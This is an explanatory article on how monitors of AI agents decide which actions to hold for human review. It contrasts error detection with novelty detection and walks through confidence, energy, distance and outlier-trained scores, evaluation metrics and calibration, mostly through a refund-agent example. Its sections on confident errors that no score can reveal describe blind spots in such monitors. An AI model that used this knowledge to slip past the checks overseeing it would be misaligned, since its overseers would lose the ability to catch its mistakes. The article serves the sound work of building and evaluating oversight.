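# Error detection and novelty detection in the monitoring of AI agents

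## Familiar errors, novel inputs and the four cases a monitor meets

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading a message, looking something up, or calling a tool and acting on the result. A monitor is a second program that watches the agent and decides whether to allow an action or hold it, usually so that a person can check it. The monitor can base this decision on two kinds of score. An error detector is a score meant to rank the agent's wrong outputs below its right ones. A novelty detector is a score meant to separate situations unlike the agent's training or test data from familiar ones, whether or not the agent handles them correctly.

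Error detection and novelty detection are related, since models tend to do worse on unfamiliar material, but they flag different cases. In experiments, a detector that is good at one is often poor at the other. Agents also take many steps per task, which adds difficulties, but a single decision is enough to show how the two differ.

### One agent, four cases

The retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service, has agents that handle refunds for an online shop. They look up orders, follow written rules on returns and exchanges, and can transfer the customer to a human. Their usual mistakes are about money. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on the benchmark's airline tasks and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

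Suppose the shop's agent learned from ordinary returns of clothes and shoes, and its developers tested it on similar returns. Four things can then happen.

| Case | Example | Error detector should | Novelty detector should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | A customer returns unworn shoes; the agent refunds the price paid | pass | pass |
| Familiar and wrong | A customer returns one item from a three-for-two offer; the agent refunds the full list price | flag | pass |
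| Novel and right | The order database has new field names and a new date format; the agent still refunds the correct sum | pass | flag |
| Novel and wrong | A customer cancels a subscription, a product the shop has just begun to sell; the agent applies the rule for shoes | flag | flag |

Only the subscription should set off both detectors. A perfect novelty detector lets the overpaid three-for-two refund through, because the shop has seen hundreds of such orders. It also sends the correct refund from the altered database to a reviewer, who will find nothing to fix. A perfect error detector classifies both refunds correctly, but gives no warning that the database has changed until refunds start to go wrong.

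Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made the same distinction for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They compared the training distribution with the model's scope, their term for all the inputs on which the model is correct, and found that the two only partly overlap. A monitor makes the system less available when it raises alarms on novel inputs that the model gets right, and less safe when it misses familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The scope also depends on the particular model. If the shop replaces its agent's model with a better one that learned from the same data, the agent will get some refunds right that it used to get wrong, but the same requests will still be novel. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor's real task is to catch errors and that novelty is only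 a proxy for error. Their conclusion is persuasive when wrong outputs are the only harm and somebody can establish afterwards which outputs were wrong. It is less clearly persuasive when operators want to hear about a change before it does any harm.

### What counts as novel

A familiar, or "in-distribution", input comes from the same source as the data used to train the model or fit the monitor. A novel, or "out-of-distribution" (OOD), input comes from a different source. It can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct answers stay valid. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the distribution of answers given an input, P(y|x), does not. The renamed database fields are a covariate shift. When an input belongs to an unseen class, the correct answer is not among those the model can give. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set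 Recognition* (2024) illustrates covariate shift with a vision system that has to work at night and an unseen class with one that encounters its first bicycle, and argues that each calls for its own detector.

The form of novelty determines which of the four cases can arise. A classifier that has only the labels "cat" and "dog" cannot label a frog correctly. As Guérin and colleagues point out, this means that no input from an unseen class can be "novel and right", so every correct novelty alarm is also a correct error alarm. Under covariate shift, many inputs can be "novel and right". An agent has slightly more freedom than a classifier because it can respond correctly to something it does not know, for example by handing the subscription customer to a human.

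The border between familiar and novel inputs is blurred. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as the brightness increased. No step in that series marks where the pictures became novel. Unseen classes also differ in how close they are to the known ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A meerkat is close to the known classes, a photograph of a house number is far from them, and an ape of an unknown breed still belongs to a known class. Researchers mostly draw the border by convention, counting the test portion of the original dataset as familiar and a second dataset, or a distorted copy of the first, as novel. Published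 figures for novelty detection measure how well a score separates those two groups.

### Ten refunds and how to score them

A detector scores each case and compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. In the invented example below, the score is the agent's confidence that its refund is correct.

| Request | Confidence | Input | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | familiar | right |
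| 2 | 0.97 | familiar | wrong |
| 3 | 0.95 | novel | right |
| 4 | 0.92 | novel | right |
| 5 | 0.90 | familiar | right |
| 6 | 0.85 | familiar | right |
| 7 | 0.80 | familiar | right |
| 8 | 0.70 | familiar | wrong |
| 9 | 0.60 | familiar | right |
| 10 | 0.40 | novel | wrong |

If the monitor passes every refund with a confidence of at least 0.75, seven of the ten go through, so the coverage, the share of cases the monitor lets through, is 70%. One of the seven is wrong, so the selective risk, the error rate among the cases let through, is 1/7 or about 14%, compared with 30% with no monitor. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk further, but at 0.96 only requests 1 and 2 pass, and the risk rises to 50%.

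To judge a score without committing to one threshold, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. Letting through the most confident refund, then the top two, and so on down the list gives

(0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 2/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 10 ≈ 0.237.

A score that ranked all three wrong refunds lowest would reach 0.065. Request 2 contributes 0.193 of the 0.237, because it counts against the monitor at nearly every level of coverage and weighs most where few cases pass. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider that weight excessive. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the errors let through by all ten requests instead of by those that passed. It gives 0.13 here, of which request 2 contributes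 0.09. Using AUGRC instead changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Seven right and three wrong refunds make 21 pairs. One right refund ranks above request 2, six rank above request 8 and seven rank above request 10, so 14 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC for errors is 67%. The same confidences can also serve as a novelty score, on the theory that the agent should be less confident in unfamiliar situations. Seven familiar and three novel requests also make 21 pairs. The novel requests have 2, 2 and 7 familiar requests ranked above them, so only 11 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC for novelty is 52%, barely better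 than guessing.

Papers on novelty detection often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95. Positives here are the cases that should pass, so FPR@95 is the share of unwanted cases that also pass when the threshold is low enough to pass 95% of the positives. With only seven right refunds, reaching 95% means passing all seven. This lowers the threshold to 0.60, where two of the three wrong refunds also pass, so FPR@95 is 67%.

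Jaeger and colleagues stress that AUROC does not account for how often the model errs. Some detectors change how the model trains. If one of them causes the model to make more mistakes that are easy to spot, its AUROC can go up while more errors reach the user. AURC would reflect the extra errors, so they recommend it as the main measure.

### Unsure errors and confident errors

The agent hesitated somewhat when it got requests 8 and 10 wrong, and a confidence threshold is meant to catch such errors, which can be common. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which estimates the confidence of language models and agents, only 28% of the least confident tenth of episodes were correct, and the least confident fifth contained half of all errors. The other half were in episodes rated safer.

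Request 2 is a confident error, meaning that the model gave a wrong output a high confidence score. An error detector that relies on this score misses the error because the score wrongly suggests that the output is correct. The monitor would need a threshold above 0.97 to catch request 2, and it would then hold back nine refunds out of ten, six of them correct. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) uses an older name for such cases, "unknown unknowns", and explains that they are harmful because people take few precautions around predictions that look safe.

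Even when a model's confidence is calibrated, one in twenty of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.95 will be wrong. An error rate well above that is a problem. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two small language models were right on only about 74% of the questions they answered with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Discarding the least confident 30% of those answers raised accuracy to 79% for one model and 82% for the other.

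Asking the model the same question several times and looking for disagreement also fails when the model repeats its mistake. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examines systems that look up documents before they answer. With five sampled answers per question, a detector that measures disagreement could find at most 41% of the errors in one set-up and 58% in another, because in the rest all five answers agreed. Even with 20 samples, all the answers agreed for 68% of the errors on one set of questions.

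A novelty detector can catch a confident error if the input is new. Even if the subscription refund came with a confidence of 0.99, the detector could still measure how unusual the request was. Request 2 is both familiar and confidently wrong, so even a perfect novelty detector would pass it. Combining the confidence and novelty scores does not help catch confident mistakes in routine business, so a monitor needs other evidence for those, such as a check of the sum against the order.

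### One baseline, two tasks and several research fields

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested one simple score on both error detection and novelty detection. A neural classifier computes a raw number z for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing e^(z_k) for each class k by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. The score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the class the model chooses. They treated a low MSP as a warning of an error in one set of tests and of a novel input in the other.

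| Model's task | AUROC for errors | AUROC for novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 85% (printed letters) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 95% (pictures of scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 87% | 91% (pictures of scenes) |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 82% | 94% (reviews from other collections) |
| Newsgroup posts by topic | 89% | 75% (topics left out of training) |
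| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 96% | 80% (tweets), 61% (blogs) |

The MSP beat random guessing in every test and became the baseline for later work on both tasks. It was misleading as a literal probability. The CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers had an average MSP of 80%, and the digit classifier gave pure random noise an average of 91%. The ranking was still informative, because right answers on familiar inputs tended to score even higher. A high AUROC can also make a detector of rare events look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, where only 5% of answers were wrong, the AUROC was 93%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged answers really are errors, was 43%, compared with 5% for a random score.

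The last row of the table shows that a score can detect errors well and novelty poorly. The score found the newspaper model's errors almost perfectly but could barely tell blogs from newspapers. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments shows why. They added background noise to recordings, which made the inputs plainly novel but barely raised the network's error rate, from 29.7% on clean speech to 30.4%. The network's confidence therefore gave little sign of the noise, and the average AUROC for novelty was 80%. A separate module that learned to recognise distorted inputs reached 97%.

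Later research split the tasks among separate fields. By 2022, Jaeger and colleagues counted four whose stated aim was to catch a classifier's failures. Misclassification detection ranked right answers against wrong ones, usually on familiar data. Out-of-distribution detection separated datasets, and its standard test gave credit for accepting a familiar input even when the classifier had got it wrong. Selective classification studied the trade-off between risk and coverage, and work on predictive uncertainty evaluated the classifier's probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues were the first to compare three closely related methods from these fields. Safety engineers had their own tradition of checking whether a system is operating within the conditions it was designed for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*,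 a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, describe these lines of work as having "largely evolved in isolation". Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that most studies still treated error detection and novelty detection as independent problems, each with its own benchmarks and algorithms.

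## How error detectors and novelty detectors compute their scores

A neural classifier's early layers turn an input into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, called features. The last layer combines the features into raw numbers z, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities p. These steps discard information, so different inputs can have the same features, and different sets of logits can give the same probabilities. Most error detectors use the probabilities, while most novelty detectors use the logits or the features.

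### Scores for errors

The simplest error score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the model assigns to its chosen class. The MSP can be high even when the answer is wrong, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute to the exponential in the softmax. With two classes, a difference of only 3 between the logits gives an MSP of 95%.

The entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, also reflects how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. This difference rarely matters in practice when there are few classes. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of a ten-class image classifier, found that MSP and entropy ranked the test images in almost exactly the same order.

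Both scores fail when the model is confident and wrong. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* had an average MSP of 0.981 on 1,000 images, of which it got only 92.4% right. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, tried to get more out of the same probabilities by learning from labelled examples of right and wrong predictions. Their score is

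s(x) = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij p_i p_j,

where the weight d_ij is large if classes i and j share probability more often in wrong predictions than in right ones. The most common mistakes in *ShiftGuard* were confusions of cats and dogs, so for a classifier like that one, a little probability left on "dog" next to a confident "cat" would count for more than the same amount left on "ship". The method needs a few hundred to a few thousand labelled predictions. It let through the fewest errors in 11 of 20 experiments at a threshold that passed 95% of right answers, but its AUROC was similar to that of simpler scores.

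A trained confidence head is a small extra network that learns to predict how far to trust the classifier. The best-known design is ConfidNet, from *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). Its training target is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If the classifier gives 0.90 to "refund" and 0.08 to "exchange", and the right answer is "exchange", the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.90 but the target is 0.08. The right answer is unknown when the system is running, so the head estimates the target from the classifier's features. Training freezes the classifier and adjusts the head to minimise the squared difference between its output and the target. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis on ConfidNet, reports that this finer-grained target works better than plain "right" and "wrong" labels when few errors are available.

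Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that modern networks often classify nearly all of their training data correctly, which leaves a head trained to detect errors with few mistakes to learn from. Making the head bigger does not help, since *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) found that adding layers to ConfidNet made no difference. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared three ways of training a network to estimate its own confidence, including ConfidNet. Deep Gamblers, which gives the classifier an option to abstain during training, had the best results on familiar images in all four datasets.

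### Agreement under small changes

Another approach is to change the input slightly and run the classifier again, on the theory that a fragile prediction is more likely to be wrong. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this idea in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They made six mildly altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it by two degrees, blurring it or compressing it. They then computed two quantities:

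label stability = the share of copies that keep the original class,

confidence deviation = the average of |c − c_k|,

where c is the MSP on the original image and c_k is the MSP on copy k. Their consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation.

Across 16 combinations of convolutional network architecture and dataset, the average AUROC for detecting errors was 87.6% for MSP, 87.0% for entropy, 81.9% for the consistency score and 70.0% for label stability alone. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Label stability did no better than guessing (51%) among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, where help with detecting errors is most needed.

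Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. The margin γ is the gap between the two highest logits, and Δ is the vector of changes in the logits when the image changes. The label flips only if these changes close the gap, which requires γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖. A flip could therefore add information beyond the margin only if the logits moved further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. They found almost no difference, with an AUROC of 51.5%. A flip mostly indicates that the margin was small, which the MSP already shows.

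The method did help on distorted images. On noisy photographs, comparing each image with a blurred copy detected errors with an AUROC of 88%, against 75% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes probably depended on the noise. This gain is hard to use in practice. When Kalita and Singh added the consistency scores to a detector that had learned only from clean images, the improvement on noisy ones shrank to about one percentage point. Averaging the probabilities over several copies worked better than counting disagreements. On clean images, it raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9% for a group of networks trained on CIFAR-10, presumably because the average is a better estimate of the probabilities.

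### Novelty scores from the logits

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit rises by 4, the probabilities stay the same. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that the overall level is useful for detecting novelty, because training tends to push it up for familiar inputs. Their energy score is

E(x) = −log Σ_j e^(z_j).

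Researchers usually report the negative energy, so that a high value means "familiar". *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed an even simpler score, the maximum logit, which is the largest z.

Suppose the online shop uses a small classifier to sort messages into "refund", "exchange" and "repair". The logits below are invented.

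| Message | Logits | MSP | Negative energy | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "These shoes are too small" | (9, 8, 1) | 0.73 | 9.31 | 9 |
| B: "Cancel my subscription" | (5, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 5.01 | 5 |
| C: a message in an unknown language | (2, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 2.55 | 2 |

For message A, the sum of the exponentials is e^9 + e^8 + e^1 ≈ 11,087. The MSP is e^9 / 11,087 ≈ 0.73 and the negative energy is log 11,087 ≈ 9.31. Message A is ordinary, but it could lead to a refund or an exchange, so the classifier may well choose wrongly. Message B concerns a product that did not exist when the classifier was trained. The evidence for "refund" is weak, but there is none for the alternatives, so "refund" gets nearly all the probability.

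MSP ranks the messages B, A, C, and negative energy ranks them A, B, C. An MSP threshold of 0.9 holds back A and C and lets the subscription through. An energy threshold of 7 holds back B and C and lets the ambiguous message through. The two scores are closely related, since

log MSP = maximum logit − negative energy.

The maximum logit and the negative energy both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of that signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network assigned an MSP of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

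With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, MSP passed an average of 51% of novel images across six sets, while energy passed 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% with energy, and it fell for house numbers and textures. In Kalita and Singh's later tests on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, energy and MSP tied, with AUROCs of 89% for house numbers and 85% for pictures from CIFAR-100. Energy's advantage evidently depends on the network and its training.

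The maximum logit addresses a problem that MSP has when many classes are similar. A classifier trained to distinguish 50 dog breeds may split its probability among several breeds when given an ordinary photograph of a terrier. The MSP is then low even though the photograph resembles the training data, while the largest logit can still be high. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the maximum logit beat MSP by more than ten points of AUROC in some large-scale tests but made little difference on CIFAR-10. With few classes, the maximum logit is also close to the negative energy, which exceeds it by at most log K for K classes, or 2.3 for ten.

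Logit scores fail when a novel input happens to produce a high logit. They also differ in how they use the logits of the classes the model did not choose. In the energy score, a high second logit counts as a sign of familiarity. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that novel images tend to have higher logits for the unchosen classes than familiar images do, and proposed the average gap between the top logit and the rest as a score. The gaps for the three messages are 4.5, 5 and 1, so this score would rank the subscription as the most familiar, as MSP does.

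### Novelty scores from distances

Instead of using the logits, a detector can measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training data. The distance needs a sensible unit. If one feature normally varies by 10 and another by 0.1, a deviation of 1 is unremarkable in one and extreme in the other. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing by the normal spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of an input with features f is

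M(x) = max_c −(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

which is the negative squared distance to the nearest class. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, MSP flagged 32% of house numbers and this score flagged 55%. The figure reached 96% after two additions: a small change to each image that raises its score, and a weighted combination of distances from several layers of the network.

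The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that these distributions all have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested a network's features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that they were not normally distributed. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the score failed to flag 9% of house numbers but 84% of pictures of places. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the method has also run into numerical problems with 1,000 classes.

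Sun and colleagues propose a score that makes no assumption about shape. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of all training images, and measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

r_k(x) = ‖f* − f_(k)‖.

They tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used a validation procedure to choose 50 for CIFAR-10. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, which requires no novel images. At that threshold, 28% of house-number images and 48% of place images also passed. Across five sets of novel images, an average of 29% passed, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis and 58% for MSP.

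How well distance scores work depends on the features used to compute them. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier's features before they rescaled them. When they trained the network to place images of the same class close together, the average share of novel images that passed as familiar dropped from 29% to 11%. Even then, 39% of CIFAR-100 images passed, because they look much like those in CIFAR-10. If a network's features don't capture what makes an input new, the input will lie close to familiar ones and its distance score won't show that it is new.

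### Training on example outliers

The novelty scores above need only familiar data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also gave the classifier examples of what does not belong. Their training objective adds a term to the usual one:

average of −log p_y(x) over familiar inputs + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) over outliers.

The added term, weighted by λ, is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier x′. After training, a low MSP flags an input as novel. The training outliers and the novel test inputs came from different datasets. The AUROC for detecting novelty rose from 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10, from 65% to 92% on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and from 83% to 98% on newsgroup posts.

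The choice of outliers is crucial. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted by noise, the network quickly memorised what the noise looked like and became no better at detecting anything else. A large and varied collection of real pictures worked much better. A network for reading house numbers could even detect emojis as outliers after training with ordinary photographs as its outliers. An online shop would need a similarly varied collection of messages unrelated to its business, and it could not be certain that unfamiliar messages it received later would resemble them.

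Outlier training also works with energy. Liu and colleagues penalised the network whenever a familiar image had an energy above one limit or an outlier had an energy below another. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of novel images that passed as familiar from 33% to 3%, compared with 9% for the original version.

### Which scores lead now

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran the largest recent comparison, testing about twenty scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer type of image network). Scores based on probabilities were best at detecting errors on familiar images for both networks. MSP and a generalised form of entropy were among the best, ahead of specialised novelty detectors.

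No novelty score was best in every test. On the convolutional network, energy, maximum logit and a neighbour-based score did best when the novel images were similar to the familiar ones. When the images were very different, scores based on the distance to a decision boundary or on similarity to a typical member of each class did best. On the transformer, the best scores were one based on the network's gradients and one based on how well its features could be reconstructed from a compressed description. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the structure of a network's features matters more than how sophisticated the score is. Someone building a monitor can therefore use MSP to detect errors with some confidence, but should test several novelty scores on the network in question. The comparison covers only small images in at most 200 classes, so the exact ranking may not hold for other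 systems.

### Calibration is not ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

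where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total.

An error detector needs higher scores for right answers than for wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC for errors is 50%, no better than chance, because every answer gets the same score. A classifier that reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one is badly overconfident about its errors, but a threshold between the two values separates all of them from the right answers.

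Zhu and colleagues split the expected loss of a probability estimate into three parts: calibration loss, grouping loss and a remainder that no model can avoid. Grouping loss arises when cases with different true chances of being right receive the same confidence. The forecaster has no calibration loss but a large grouping loss. A method can thus reduce calibration loss while increasing grouping loss, and ECE will show only the improvement.

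Zhu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training networks with several methods known to improve calibration. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1. Mixup trains on blends of two images. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors with a ResNet110 network.

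| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.13% | 84.91% |
| Label smoothing | 81.41% | 82.40% |
| Mixup | 86.21% | 84.60% |
| Focal loss | 90.66% | 84.63% |

Label smoothing damaged the ranking most. On CIFAR-10 the AURC, the average error rate among accepted answers, rose from 0.0095 to 0.0259, although the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues explain that the method lowers confidence on all images, including easy ones that the network gets right. This erases the information about which images were hard, and more right and wrong answers end up with the same confidence. Focal loss barely changed the ranking. On CIFAR-100 it cut the ECE from 15% to 6% and left the AUROC about the same.

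Temperature scaling is a correction applied after training. It divides all logits by one number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a validation set. In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.76% without it and 89.15% with it. Even when they chose T on the test data, which a real user cannot do, the AUROC reached only 90.88%. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the inputs, because the MSP depends only on the gap between the logits and dividing by T scales every gap by the same factor. With more classes, the order can shift a little. Calibration still helps anyone who wants to read a confidence as a probability, for example to weigh the expected loss from an error, but it does little to help a monitor pick out wrong answers.

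### Confident errors that no score can reveal

Every score so far is a function of what the model computes from the input. If a right answer and a wrong one have the same features, they also have the same logits, probabilities, energy and distances, so no formula based on these can tell them apart. Scores that rerun the model on altered inputs have a similar limit. Kalita and Singh prove that if the changes in the logits carry no information about correctness beyond what the original logits carry, adding them cannot improve on the best score from the original logits alone. A model can come to make such errors in at least three ways.

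Both kinds of detector can miss errors that come from wrong training labels. Suppose a shop's staff used to refund the full list price on three-for-two offers, and the records count those refunds as correct. An agent trained on the records will repeat the mistake with high confidence. A confidence head trained on the same records will score it as correct, and a novelty detector will find hundreds of similar cases. Nothing in the data marks these refunds as wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) estimates which individual predictions are at risk, but its method requires a noise model, which is an assumption about how often the labels of different kinds of case are wrong.

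*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that scattered label errors, by contrast, can leave a classifier with a group of low-confidence mistakes on familiar inputs. The scores of these mistakes overlap with those of novel inputs, so a novelty detector flags them as novel. High-confidence mistakes were often easier to separate from novel inputs, so a novelty detector tends to pass them as familiar.

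Learned shortcuts also cause confident errors. In most of the shop's past orders, the price paid equals the list price, so an agent can do well in training by always refunding the list price. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) studies this problem in a simple setting with two features, one that determines the correct label and one that only tends to agree with it in the training data. A model that relies on the second feature is highly confident throughout a large region where it is wrong, because the shortcut shaped its uncertainty as well as its predictions. This also hampers active learning, in which people label the cases the model is least sure about, because those cases never come from the region with the errors.

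The third source is missing information. Suppose 3% of customers who ask for a refund have already received one by telephone, but the database does not record it. An ideal model would give every refund request a confidence of 0.97 and be perfectly calibrated, but it would still be confidently wrong about the 3%, because their requests look exactly like the others.

The missing fact can also be about the whole stream of inputs. Kalita and Singh examined networks that sort retinal scans into four diagnoses. Drusen, which are deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable under small changes as its other answers. Correcting the logits for the true frequencies of the four diagnoses raised the average share of drusen cases the networks recognised from 14%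 to 53%. No single scan contains those frequencies, so somebody has to supply them or estimate them from many cases.

Detecting these errors requires information from outside the model. A second model can provide that information if it learned from different data or has access to different records. Small variations on the same model add little. Kalita and Singh trained five final layers on the same features and averaged their probabilities, which raised the AUROC for errors only from 85.1% to 85.4%. If a second model repeats 80% of the first one's confident errors, comparing their answers can expose at most the other 20%. People can also review a random sample of confident answers. This finds errors of every kind, but it is slow. If 2% of confident answers are wrong, a reviewer has to check about 50 to find one.

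Checking the result directly, such as by comparing the refund with the order, often takes fewer resources. This check catches the three-for-two error whether the agent's confidence was 0.60 or 0.99, but it depends on a correct payment record and covers only the property it tests. For example, it would approve a refund of the right amount to a customer who had already obtained a refund by telephone.

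## Why the best rule for one task is wrong for the other

Even if a monitor had the exact value of every relevant probability instead of a network's estimate, the best rule for detecting errors would still differ from the best rule for detecting novelty, because the two rules depend on different quantities. Better training therefore cannot remove the conflict between them.

### The best rule for errors

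Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and a review cost c, somewhere between 0 and 1. For an input x, let P(y|x) be the probability that y is the correct class. The best guess is the most probable class, and it is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y|x). Letting the answer through therefore costs 1 − max P(y|x) on average, and holding it back costs c. The monitor should let it through when the first cost is no greater than the second:

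accept if max_y P(y|x) ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces to work from 1970. If a wrong refund costs the online shop $20 and a review costs $2, then c is 0.1, and refunds with at least a 90% chance of being right should go through without review. The exact probability matters only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

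Franc and colleagues prove that a threshold on the risk of error is also best when the shop puts no price on reviews and instead wants the highest coverage at a given error rate, or the lowest error rate at a given coverage. The same holds for an imperfect classifier, as long as the monitor uses the probability that the classifier's actual answer is wrong. In practice, the monitor has only estimates of these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

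Chow's rule does not take into account how common x is. It uses the probabilities P(y|x), which compare the known classes on the assumption that one of them is correct. The rule would therefore accept the shop's message about cancelling a subscription, which has an MSP of 0.99.

### The best rule for novelty

Let p_fam(x) and p_nov(x) be the densities of familiar and novel inputs, meaning how likely each source is to produce an input like x. If a share π of all inputs is familiar, Bayes' rule gives

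P(novel | x) = (1 − π) p_nov(x) / [π p_fam(x) + (1 − π) p_nov(x)].

If a false alarm costs as much as a missed novel input, the monitor should flag x when this probability exceeds one half, which means

flag if p_nov(x) / p_fam(x) > π / (1 − π).

The left side is the density ratio. It has to exceed 1 if half of all inputs are novel, and 99 if one in a hundred is. Zhang and Wischik (2022) explain in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* why the ratio is the right score even when nobody knows π. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a threshold on the ratio catches the most novel inputs at any fixed rate of false alarms, because it flags inputs first where novel ones most outnumber familiar ones. The ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC.

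The density ratio has no term for classes or answers, so it stays the same whichever agent the shop uses. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), accordingly treats ambiguity and novelty as separate reasons to abstain. It notes that a filter that shares no information with the model is typically used only to reject novel inputs.

Unlike Chow's rule, the density ratio requires knowledge of inputs that nobody has seen yet. A common shortcut is to flag inputs with a low familiar density. This is optimal if novel inputs are equally likely everywhere, an assumption that Zhang and Wischik trace to C. M. Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. As *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows, the shortcut ranks inputs in exactly the same order as a perfect classifier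 trained to tell familiar inputs from uniform noise, but real novel inputs rarely look like noise.

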